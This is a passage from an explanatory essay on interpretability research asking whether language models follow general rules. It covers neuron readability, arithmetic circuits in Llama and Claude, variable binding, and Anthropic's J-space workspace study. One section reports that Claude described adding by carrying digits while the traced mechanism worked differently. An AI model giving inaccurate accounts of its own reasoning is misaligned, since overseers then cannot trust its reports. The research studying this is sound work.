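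Wu's team could not get a meaningful guarantee from either earlier account. Their own explanation, which combined elements of both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. Proving such a guarantee is a more demanding test than finding a pattern that correlates with a rule, and it penalizes arbitrary translations because every step has to hold for the actual weights. But more than half of these tiny networks lack a guarantee that strong, and nobody has managed anything comparable for an entire large language model.

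### Whether a network has parts of its own

All these replies would be stronger if networks came with natural parts, because a translation would then have to respect them. Individual neurons are the obvious candidates, but many researchers gave up on them because a neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%. The leading theory was superposition, in which a network with more features to represent than neurons spreads the features over combinations of neurons. Researchers then need to train a second model to separate the features.

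Williams and colleagues note that the number of features this separation produces, and how fine-grained they are, depend partly on settings that researchers choose. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, and that a feature labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. Williams and colleagues think it may be a mistake to expect one true decomposition, and advise researchers to choose among several depending on whether they want to predict, explain or intervene. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't make every decomposition acceptable. For example, the clock and pizza accounts can't both be true, at the same level of detail, of a network that uses only one of them.

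In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to establish the older view, reversed his position. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the famous evidence for superposition was misread and that a network's own neurons are its natural parts. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activity. They estimate that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent muddle to the way neurons' jobs grow during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

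The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape found in both. This is a small case of Quine's problem, since "cat or car" and "V shape" may fit the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs equally well. Testing it on V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars could distinguish the two descriptions. An older explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, reports that researchers had tried this kind of test on such neurons by generating images that activated them strongly, and had found only cats and cars. Either that search missed something or the V shape does not fully explain the neuron's responses.

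Other researchers were not persuaded that much had changed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the adding network and is now at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. His own work had given him reasons for caution, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) he and his colleagues had explained why their team was turning away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and agrees that some readers have taken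 it too far.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Someone could label every gear in a clock by what makes it turn and still not know how the clock keeps time, so an extracted rule has to specify how the parts combine.

Evidence published since then supports the claim about parts better than any claim about rules. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, finds that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that these descriptions help to predict when they fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a version of Llama responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to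 one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons are related to that fact. So a readable part is rarely a separable cause of the kind Evans and Davies had in mind. If a model's knowledge that Paris is in France depends on many neurons, each of which also helps with other facts, the common cause may be a pattern across them.

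Larger models make this harder. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of one model that were in use at each token, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even if people can understand each neuron, explaining how the model handles a single word may require far more of them than anyone could follow. Whether a short rule would summarize what they do together is a separate question.

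## Whether the network has one general rule or many special ones

Someone who has learned to add, rather than just memorized answers, can work out 4,817 + 2,396 without having seen that sum before. Most views on which a machine could reason require this kind of ability, since they require a rule that applies to new cases because of their form. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject the direct route from rain to wet streets for this reason. Brandom and Buckner don't require a formal rule, but a system that could only repeat the steps in its training data would hardly satisfy them either. So even when researchers are sure that a network contains a rule, they still need to know how many cases it covers.

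### Signs of a rule in people

Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992), in *The case for rules in reasoning*, defended the idea that people use abstract rules, against theories in which they mostly compare a new problem with ones they remember. The idea goes back to Plato, and as Smith and colleagues point out, it was the rationale for teaching syllogisms and Latin. They proposed eight signs that people are using a rule:

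1. They do as well with unfamiliar material as with familiar material.
2. They do as well with abstract material as with concrete material.
3. Early in learning, they apply the rule to exceptions, as children do when they say "goed".
4. They do worse as a problem requires more rules.
5. Using the rule on one problem makes the next problem of that kind easier.
6. They mention the rule, or part of it, when they think aloud.
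7. Training in the abstract rule helps them with particular problems.
8. Training in one subject helps them in another subject where the same rule applies.

By these standards, the evidence for some rules was good. People apply modus ponens to nonsense words about as well as to familiar ones. When people learn from examples in one subject that large samples are more reliable than small ones, they also apply the rule to other subjects. Smith and colleagues also found substantial evidence for rules about causes and about permissions and obligations.

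No single sign is decisive. Hahn and Chater point out that people can compare abstract things by similarity too, as lawyers do with precedents, so success with abstract material doesn't prove that a system is using a rule. Their more basic objection is to Smith and colleagues' willingness to count a rule that was only built into the mind's hardware. Hahn and Chater argue that a system follows a rule only if it contains a representation of the rule and matches new cases against it. Otherwise, they say, we would have to admit that the planets follow Newton's laws. They concluded that ordinary trained networks neither follow rules nor judge by similarity, because activation flows through the weights and the network never matches its input with anything stored.

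That conclusion fits the networks of 1998 better than today's language models. A transformer keeps the text it has read available, and its attention heads compare the current position with earlier ones, so a rule stated in the text is available for matching. Hahn and Chater also grant that multiplying an input by a set of weights can measure similarity when all inputs have the same length, and transformers rescale their vectors to roughly the same length before each layer. The planets are also a poor comparison for a built-in rule, because a planet has no internal state that stands for a premise, whereas researchers can swap such a state in a network and see whether the conclusion changes.

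### Abilities that come together

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, gives the best-known argument that networks lack general rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn noticed that people who have one mental ability also have related ones, a pattern they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This would be surprising if people learned a language the way tourists learn a phrase book, since a tourist may know how to ask for the station without knowing how to say anything else about it.

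Inference is systematic too. People who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also conclude it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that one rule takes any thought of the form "P and Q" to "P". A network made of associations could have the link for two names and lack the one for three, so even if a particular network had both, its design wouldn't explain why. They added that a network built so that it had to be systematic would merely implement a symbol system.

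Many researchers who wanted networks to replace symbols disliked the idea that a network might implement a symbol system. But this idea is compatible with the claim that a network follows a rule, because a network that implements a symbol system follows that system's rules. Nor is a trained network necessarily unsystematic just because a network could be. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks on commands such as "walk twice" and on the word "jump" by itself. The networks nearly always failed on "jump twice". Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported that a small transformer did about as well as people on a similar test with made-up words, after training on many short tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing.

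People are not perfectly systematic either. In experiments that began with Peter Wason in the 1960s, people who could easily tell which customers in a bar to check for underage drinking often failed a problem with the same logical form about letters and numbers. A few odd gaps in a model's abilities are therefore weak evidence that it has no general rule.

### Many small rules for arithmetic

Arithmetic is a useful test because a model could do it with a general method, memorized answers or something in between. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Llama 3 8B that answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". By swapping in activations from other prompts, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, where the answer appears, the circuit needed about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's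 neurons.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or in a certain range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons are active at once. Each slightly raises the score of 158, and their combined effect is enough to make it the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the model uses neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums.

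They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these and then deleted one type at a time. Accuracy fell more on problems that fitted the deleted type than on others. The average fall was only 29 percentage points, from 95%, presumably because other types could still supply part of the answer. Deleting neurons chosen to fit a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than deleting the same number chosen at random from types that didn't fit it. The results were similar in Llama 3 70B and in two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

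Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, contrary to their expectation that it would fail where too few heuristics applied. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Someone carrying out an algorithm doesn't make mistakes for that reason. In Pythia, whose developers saved copies of it throughout training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. The network that adds modulo 113, by contrast, memorized its sums before it learned a rule.

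Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types themselves from patterns that people can recognize. Someone who looks for neurons that fit the pattern "the first number is even" will find some, but may not notice that they are parts of something larger.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied nearly the same models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found evidence of one method. They tested each model on all 10,000 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

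In all three models, the internal state for a number a is close to a fixed combination of nine values. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair puts the number on a circle that repeats after T steps, so 3, 13 and 23 share a point on the circle where T is 10. Adding the straight line for the number a turns a circle into a helix, shaped like a coiled spring. The periods make sense for numbers written in base ten, because the period-10 circle gives the last digit and the period-2 circle separates odd from even.

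To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum, inserted the state for a different first number, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum. The real state raised it by 8.34, a reconstruction from the nine values by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

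In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into scores for possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the models use the clock method, but they couldn't find where GPT-J multiplies the cosines and sines, as that method requires. They established how the model represents the two numbers and the sum, and had to guess the rule it uses to get from the numbers to the sum. The helix for the sum also explained less of what happens in Llama. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the reconstruction based on a helix worked less well than one with no helix in it.

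### What Claude does with 36 + 59

Also in 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* traced individual sums through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released the year before. The method traces paths through a replacement model, in which more readable components imitate parts of the original. Each path is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers can test by intervening on the original.

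To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One makes a rough estimate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a total ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths give the right answer.

In school, children write down the 5 and carry 1 to the tens column. Claude doesn't need to carry, because its rough total already shows that the answer is in the nineties. This works as long as the rough total is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would have been nearer to 85 and given the wrong answer.

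When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer prompt and found the same two paths as before. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, separately from learning to add. If a person mentioned carrying while thinking aloud, Smith and colleagues would count it as a sign that the person was using the rule. For a language model, mentioning the rule is almost no evidence of using it, because a model can learn to do one without the other. The sign isn't very reliable for people either. Richard Nisbett, one of the three who proposed it, had already written a 1977 paper with Timothy Wilson on how often people are wrong about the causes of their own judgements.

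The narrow step from a 6 and a 9 to a 5 was active in surprising places, although it looks like an entry in a memorized table. In a table of astronomical observations, where each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes, it was active when a period had begun at minute 6 and the model had to predict its end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this step with the one for a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998.

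An entry in a table can therefore be part of a general ability. People also memorize the sums of single digits and use them to add numbers of any length. The general part of the school method is the procedure for choosing which sum to look up next and what to do with the result. So researchers have to find out both whether a model has memorized small facts about digits and how it combines them.

### One mechanism made of many neurons

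Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, come closest to reconciling the heuristics with the helix. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does this instead of moving six places around a circle from August, even though it represents the months in order on a circle.

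Swapping internal states between the two kinds of question supports this. When the researchers copied the state for the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. At this stage the model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both end up as September. The circle of months doesn't appear at the position where the model does the addition until several layers later, so anyone who had inferred the rule from the shape of the representations would have been wrong.

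The addition takes place mostly in layer 18, in 28 neurons that make up about 0.2% of the layer. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For August plus six, the period-5 group combines remainders of 3 and 1 to get 4, the remainder when 14 is divided by 5. The period-10 group combines 8 and 6 and also gets 4. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plainer account of the same work, describes these as separate small addition problems that the model solves in parallel.

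The small periods help the model distinguish the right answer from the numbers next to it. On the circle for 100, neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart, but on the circle for 2 they are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues deleted the two neurons with a period of 2, the model's probabilities shifted toward the numbers on either side of the right one.

Individually, these neurons are much like Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. One with a period of 10 is active for the problems "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". But a list of when each neuron is active leaves out how the neurons affect the result. Each neuron pushes the result in a particular direction on its group's circle, by an amount that depends on the two inputs, and the pushes within a group add up to an arrow that points at the right remainder.

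Deleting the 28 neurons lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Deleting all the other neurons in that part of layer 18 lowered it only to 86%. This is roughly the pattern that Gareth Evans asked for, in which one internal cause underlies a family of abilities. The mechanism isn't tied to one subject, since Llama uses it for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations on numbers up to 1,000 and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it, whereas the 28 neurons are known to add numbers up to 100. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't obviously belong to any repeating pattern, but it may help with a later stage, turning the finished sum into a word. Nikankin and colleagues' neurons come from layers 16 onward, and most of those layers come after the one where Llama 3.1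 forms the sum. If the small rules serve that later stage, they would weaken the claim that the model has a general method of adding less than if they produced the sum itself.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the sum directly by moving it around the circles, but this worked only when they made the change about ten times as strong as the model's natural signal. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The account also covers only one model of modest size.

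### Where the rule stops

Llama's addition is more general than its handling of calendars. On questions that go no more than one full cycle ahead, it was right 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Most of the mistakes came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. For longer intervals, it often got the sum right but gave the wrong month. For example, twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, which is two full years plus six months, and June is the sixth month. When Llama got a month question wrong, copying its internal state into an ordinary addition problem produced the correct total in 63% of cases.

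Llama can usually work out that six months after August is February, which amounts to finding the remainder of 14 after division by 12, but it fails when asked explicitly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that symbol systems shouldn't have this sort of gap. Llama also fails the test of doing as well with abstract material as with concrete material, although so do people who can check ages in a bar but can't solve the problem about letters. The gap probably arises because Llama has one general mechanism for adding and several special ones for turning the total into a month, a day or an hour. Feucht and colleagues didn't investigate how it converts the total.

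Even the general part is more limited than the school method. All these models read a number such as 226 as a single token, and the experiments used only such numbers. A child who can add in columns can also add twenty-digit numbers, but these results don't show that a model could do so in one pass. Nikankin and colleagues expect that models that read digits separately may work differently.

### Patterns that apply to anything

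Addition is a rule about numbers, though it is useful in many subjects, whereas a rule of logic should apply to anything. To apply such a rule, a system needs variable binding, which lets any sentence fill the P in "if P then Q".

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looks for such slots in Llama 3 70B. The model's task was to continue a pattern in meaningless strings. After "bo ti bo" and "ka ru ka", the correct continuation of "me so" is "me", because the third item repeats the first. After "bo ti ti" and "ka ru ru", it is "so". An induction head does not help here because "me" and "so" are new.

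Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers convert each string into its role in the pattern, A or B. Heads in the middle layers find the pattern in the roles and predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers look up the string that has this role and output it.

Yang and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. In one prompt the pattern is ABA and the last line is "me so", which makes the answer "me", in role A. In the other the pattern is ABB and the last line is "so me", which makes the answer "me" too, but in role B. They copied the output of the middle heads from one prompt into the other. When the output from the ABB prompt is copied into the ABA prompt, the answer should stay the same if these heads carry the answer itself. If they carry the role, the model should output whatever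 has role B in the ABA prompt, which is "so", an answer that neither prompt would normally produce. The swaps moved the model's answers in this direction, and deleting the heads the researchers had identified hurt its performance on the task. They found similar heads in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but the evidence in the older and smaller GPT-2 models was weaker.

This is some of the best evidence that a language model can apply a rule based on form alone. But in these short patterns, an item's role is hard to distinguish from its position. Heads that carried the instruction "repeat the item one place back" would respond to the swap in the same way. That instruction is still general, since it works for any string, but it is simpler than a variable in logic. The task also involves no premises. Recognizing that the third item repeats the first is useful for reasoning,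 but a system that cannot reason could also do it.

### Learning to bind variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used a task where place in the row is not enough. They trained a transformer from scratch, with 12 layers and about 38 million weights, on short programs such as

a = 7, b = 3, c = a, d = b, e = c

and asked it for the value of one variable. To find e, the model has to go from e to c, from c to a, and from a to 7, while ignoring b and d. Some chains had four steps.

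At the start of training, the model guessed among the numbers. It then learned to favor values assigned in the first few lines, a shortcut that was right a little over half the time. Finally, it learned to follow the chains and got nearly every program right. Wu and colleagues swapped internal states between programs that differed in one value, and traced how that value moved through the model. The model used the residual stream as a memory with addresses, and particular attention heads copied the contents of one line to another, one step of the chain at a time.

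Gottlieb and colleagues cited findings that transformers don't use variable binding. This experiment shows that the transformer design doesn't prevent it. It doesn't show that language models trained on ordinary text use variable binding, though Chen and colleagues found closely related steps, SELECT and LOAD, in Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

Wu and colleagues found that the shortcut remained after the network learned the general method, and that the final mechanism built on it. So finding a crude heuristic in a trained model doesn't show that the model has nothing better. Beckmann and Queloz regard this mixture of sophisticated and crude mechanisms as one of the main ways language models differ from people, and as a reason for caution about trusting them.

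### Searching backward from the goal

A rule can also govern a whole search, as when someone planning a trip starts from the destination. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with six layers and about 1.2 million weights. The model received a branching tree of 16 points as a jumbled list of connections, along with the root and a goal. It had to output the path from the root to the goal, and did so correctly for 99.7% of trees it had not seen in training.

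The model works backward from the goal. This is sensible because each point in a tree has only one parent, so the model avoids the choice of branch that a search from the root would have to make at every fork. The first layer records each point's parent. Each later layer then moves one step further up from the goal until the path is complete.

To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output for another tree. If a head passes on only which point is two steps above the goal, its output for any other tree with the same point in that position should work just as well. Replacements that matched the head's proposed role did little harm to the model's performance. They would have done more harm if the head had been passing on anything else that mattered.

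With six layers, the model can climb only five steps in this way. For longer paths, it also searches backward from intermediate points at the same time and joins the pieces. As a shortcut, it lowers the score of any next point that is a dead end and not the goal. Someone who thinks the model has a general rule can compare the five-step limit to a person's limited memory, which stops people from following very long sentences but doesn't change the grammar they know. The comparison seems fair for the climbing, since every layer after the first does the same job. It is less convincing for the shortcut, which is a different rule for cases the main one can't reach.

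This mechanism looks more like working something out than any other found so far. But researchers designed the task to contain only one kind of problem, and the model can do nothing else. How far large language models take several steps without writing them down depends on what the rest of a model does with intermediate results.

### Removing what few texts use

One experiment seems to bear directly on the difference between calculation and reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues removed the parts of a model that they associated with memorized text and tested what it could still do. They used language models from the OLMo 2 family, the larger of which has 7 billion weights.

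The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights are changed in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for a direction that many of them depend on. It is low for a direction that serves one memorized passage, because changing the weights in that direction barely affects the other texts. When Merullo and colleagues removed the directions with low average curvature, the larger model went from reciting nearly all of a set of memorized passages to reciting about 3% of them.

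Scores on arithmetic and fact recall fell to between 66% and 86% of their original values, while scores on logical tasks, such as working out whether a compound statement is true, stayed between 95% and 106%. The model could also still answer factual questions when given the relevant passage.

The method sorts weights by how many texts depend on them, not by whether they calculate or reason, so the result doesn't establish that calculation and reasoning are separate inside the model, or that calculation is closer to memory. Words like "if", "not" and "or" are everywhere in ordinary writing, while sums are comparatively rare. If a model had learned from text with many sums and little logical argument, the same edit might have spared its arithmetic and damaged its logic. Training such a model would test this directly, but nobody appears to have done it.

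Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on specialized directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorized the particular sums. The addition mechanism in Llama illustrates how this could be true. It covers thousands of sums and several subjects, so it is general in the sense that matters for reasoning, but it consists largely of 28 neurons that are probably little used in processing most texts. Removing rarely used weights could destroy such a mechanism as easily as it destroys a memorized poem.

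## What the rest of the network can do with the result

After the adding network computes that 100 + 20 gives 7, it can only output the 7. No other part of the network can use it to check a bill or answer a different question. A person who reaches a conclusion by reasoning can usually use it in many ways, including some she hadn't thought of at the time. If being able to reuse a conclusion like this is part of reasoning, a network could carry out a perfectly general rule and still only be calculating.

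### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished knowledge that is in a system from knowledge that is also available to it. Karmiloff-Smith had asked children to draw a house or a person that doesn't exist. Children of about five mostly changed the shape or size of a part, or left one out. Children of about nine also moved parts around or added parts from other things, such as wings on a house. The younger children knew how to draw a house too, but their knowledge was tied to a routine for drawing ordinary ones.

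Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed that people re-encode skills they have mastered in a form that other mental processes can use. They thought the neural networks of their time did nothing like this. Researchers could analyze a trained network and find that it had sorted its inputs into sensible categories, but only the researchers could use those categories.

Gareth Evans had made a related point in his 1981 paper on tacit knowledge. He thought that a state counts as a belief only if it can serve many different projects. A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food will avoid that food, and its state may do nothing more. A man who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, feed it to an enemy, or take small doses to build up resistance.

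This suggests one way to separate reasoning from automatic calculation. If the premises support the conclusion that the shop is shut, they support it whatever the person wants to do next. She should stop planning to buy bread there and be able to warn a friend. If her state only stopped her from walking to the shop, it would be strange to call it the conclusion that the shop is shut.

Making a result available to the rest of the network can't be enough for reasoning, though. One cell in a spreadsheet can feed hundreds of formulas, and hardly anyone thinks the spreadsheet reasons. Availability is more plausible as a requirement that a system can meet to varying degrees. Llama meets it only in part, since it can find remainders when working with months but not when asked for them explicitly.

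### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In 2025 Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* described a simple case where a model uses an intermediate conclusion without writing it down. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that Dallas first activated features for Texas, which then combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which a learned direct link from Dallas to Austin would not explain.

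They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the model was both reasoning in steps, in at least a minimal sense, and using an association. The experiment shows that the step from state to capital uses whatever state it receives, but not whether the model could have used the same representation of Texas for anything other than finding a capital.

### A lens for words a model is ready to say

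*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic published in July 2026, reports a direct test of this. People can usually put into words whatever they are consciously thinking about, so the researchers looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. They then investigated what else those patterns do.

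Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer affects the end of the network. Let h(t) be the residual stream at a chosen layer and token t, and let f(t′) be the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian ∂f(t′)/∂h(t) is a table showing how much each number in f(t′) changes when each number in h(t) changes slightly. The lens uses the average

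J = average of ∂f(t′)/∂h(t) over many prompts and all t′ ≥ t.

On a single prompt, a pattern might make a word more likely only because of something peculiar to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts leaves the words that the pattern generally makes more likely. Gurnee's team used a thousand prompts, although ten were enough to give better results than two older methods.

To read an activation h, they compute

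softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, which at the end of the network are the scores for "spider" and "ant", in that order. At some middle layer the stream is (3, 1). Suppose also that, on average, raising the first number by 1 at this layer raises the final "ant" score by 1, and raising the second by 1 raises the final "spider" score by 2. Then Jh is (2, 3), and the lens favors "ant". The older method, called the logit lens, leaves out this correction and treats (3, 1) as the final scores, so it favors "spider". This omission is why it works poorly in earlier layers.

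Each word in the vocabulary has its own pattern at each layer. There are more patterns than numbers in the residual stream, so some mixture of them can probably reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore defined the J-space as the activations that a few patterns, usually 25 at most, can produce when added together in positive amounts. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

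### Swapping one thought for another

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns. An activation with five units of "spider" and one of "ant", for instance, would now have one of "spider" and five of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

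Across 50 questions with a known middle step, a swap of this kind produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap might have worked only because the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8". To test this, Gurnee's team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, as we would expect if the model works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards.

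They also checked whether the J-space was the part that mattered. For 90 such questions, they used another method to find the model's full pattern for the middle step, then split it in two. The part inside the J-space explained only about 10–15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when the researchers held the J-space part fixed. So most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

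The Dallas experiment did not show whether other processes could use the same state. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes four prompts about the capital, language, continent and currency of France. After the same swap from "France" to "China", the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, a single edit should have changed at most one answer.

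This was one of the best cases. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps put the predicted answer first, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps between countries worked 42 times out of 48, but swaps between number words never worked at ordinary strength, so the evidence for a shared state is good for countries and poor for the simplest arithmetic. Small numbers may bypass the J-space, or the model may represent them in a form that the patterns for number words don't capture.

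### The same knowledge used in two ways

Gurnee's team also found tasks that use a piece of knowledge without going through the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space while it read the question that followed. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

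The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks. A word can therefore be in the J-space without affecting what the model does, so reading the words is not enough to explain the model's behavior.

A second experiment comes closer to Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track each line's length to break it in the right place. While Sonnet 4.5 was doing this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the model's answer was 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

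The model uses its knowledge of line length for one skill, and it can also make this knowledge available when a question calls for it. The younger children in the drawing study couldn't do the same with their knowledge of houses. The model did this in the 11 passages tested without further training, although it had presumably learned how to answer questions about text during its original training. Gurnee's team doesn't know what brings information into the J-space.

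### Removing the J-space

If flexible reasoning depends on the J-space, removing the J-space should damage reasoning more than routine processing. At each token, across a range of layers, the researchers removed the ten most active word patterns. They kept the patterns for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt its unspoken steps and not its ability to say a word. They ran the removal at three strengths, which differed in how many layers they covered.

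Accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect in the intact model to near zero at the greatest strength. The model's predictions on ordinary text usually changed much less. The table compares Sonnet 4.5's performance on the other tasks with its own normal performance and with that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

| Little or no loss | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Trivia questions |
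| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarizing |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

Most of the tasks the model did badly on require it to produce an answer, and most of those it still did well on require it to choose or locate one, so the test may partly measure that difference. The results don't quite divide into reasoning and recall. Anthropic's shorter account lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, and multiple-choice questions fit that description. But trivia questions also test recall, and the model did badly on them. Translation doesn't fit neatly either, since a fluent bilingual person may do it with little deliberate thought.

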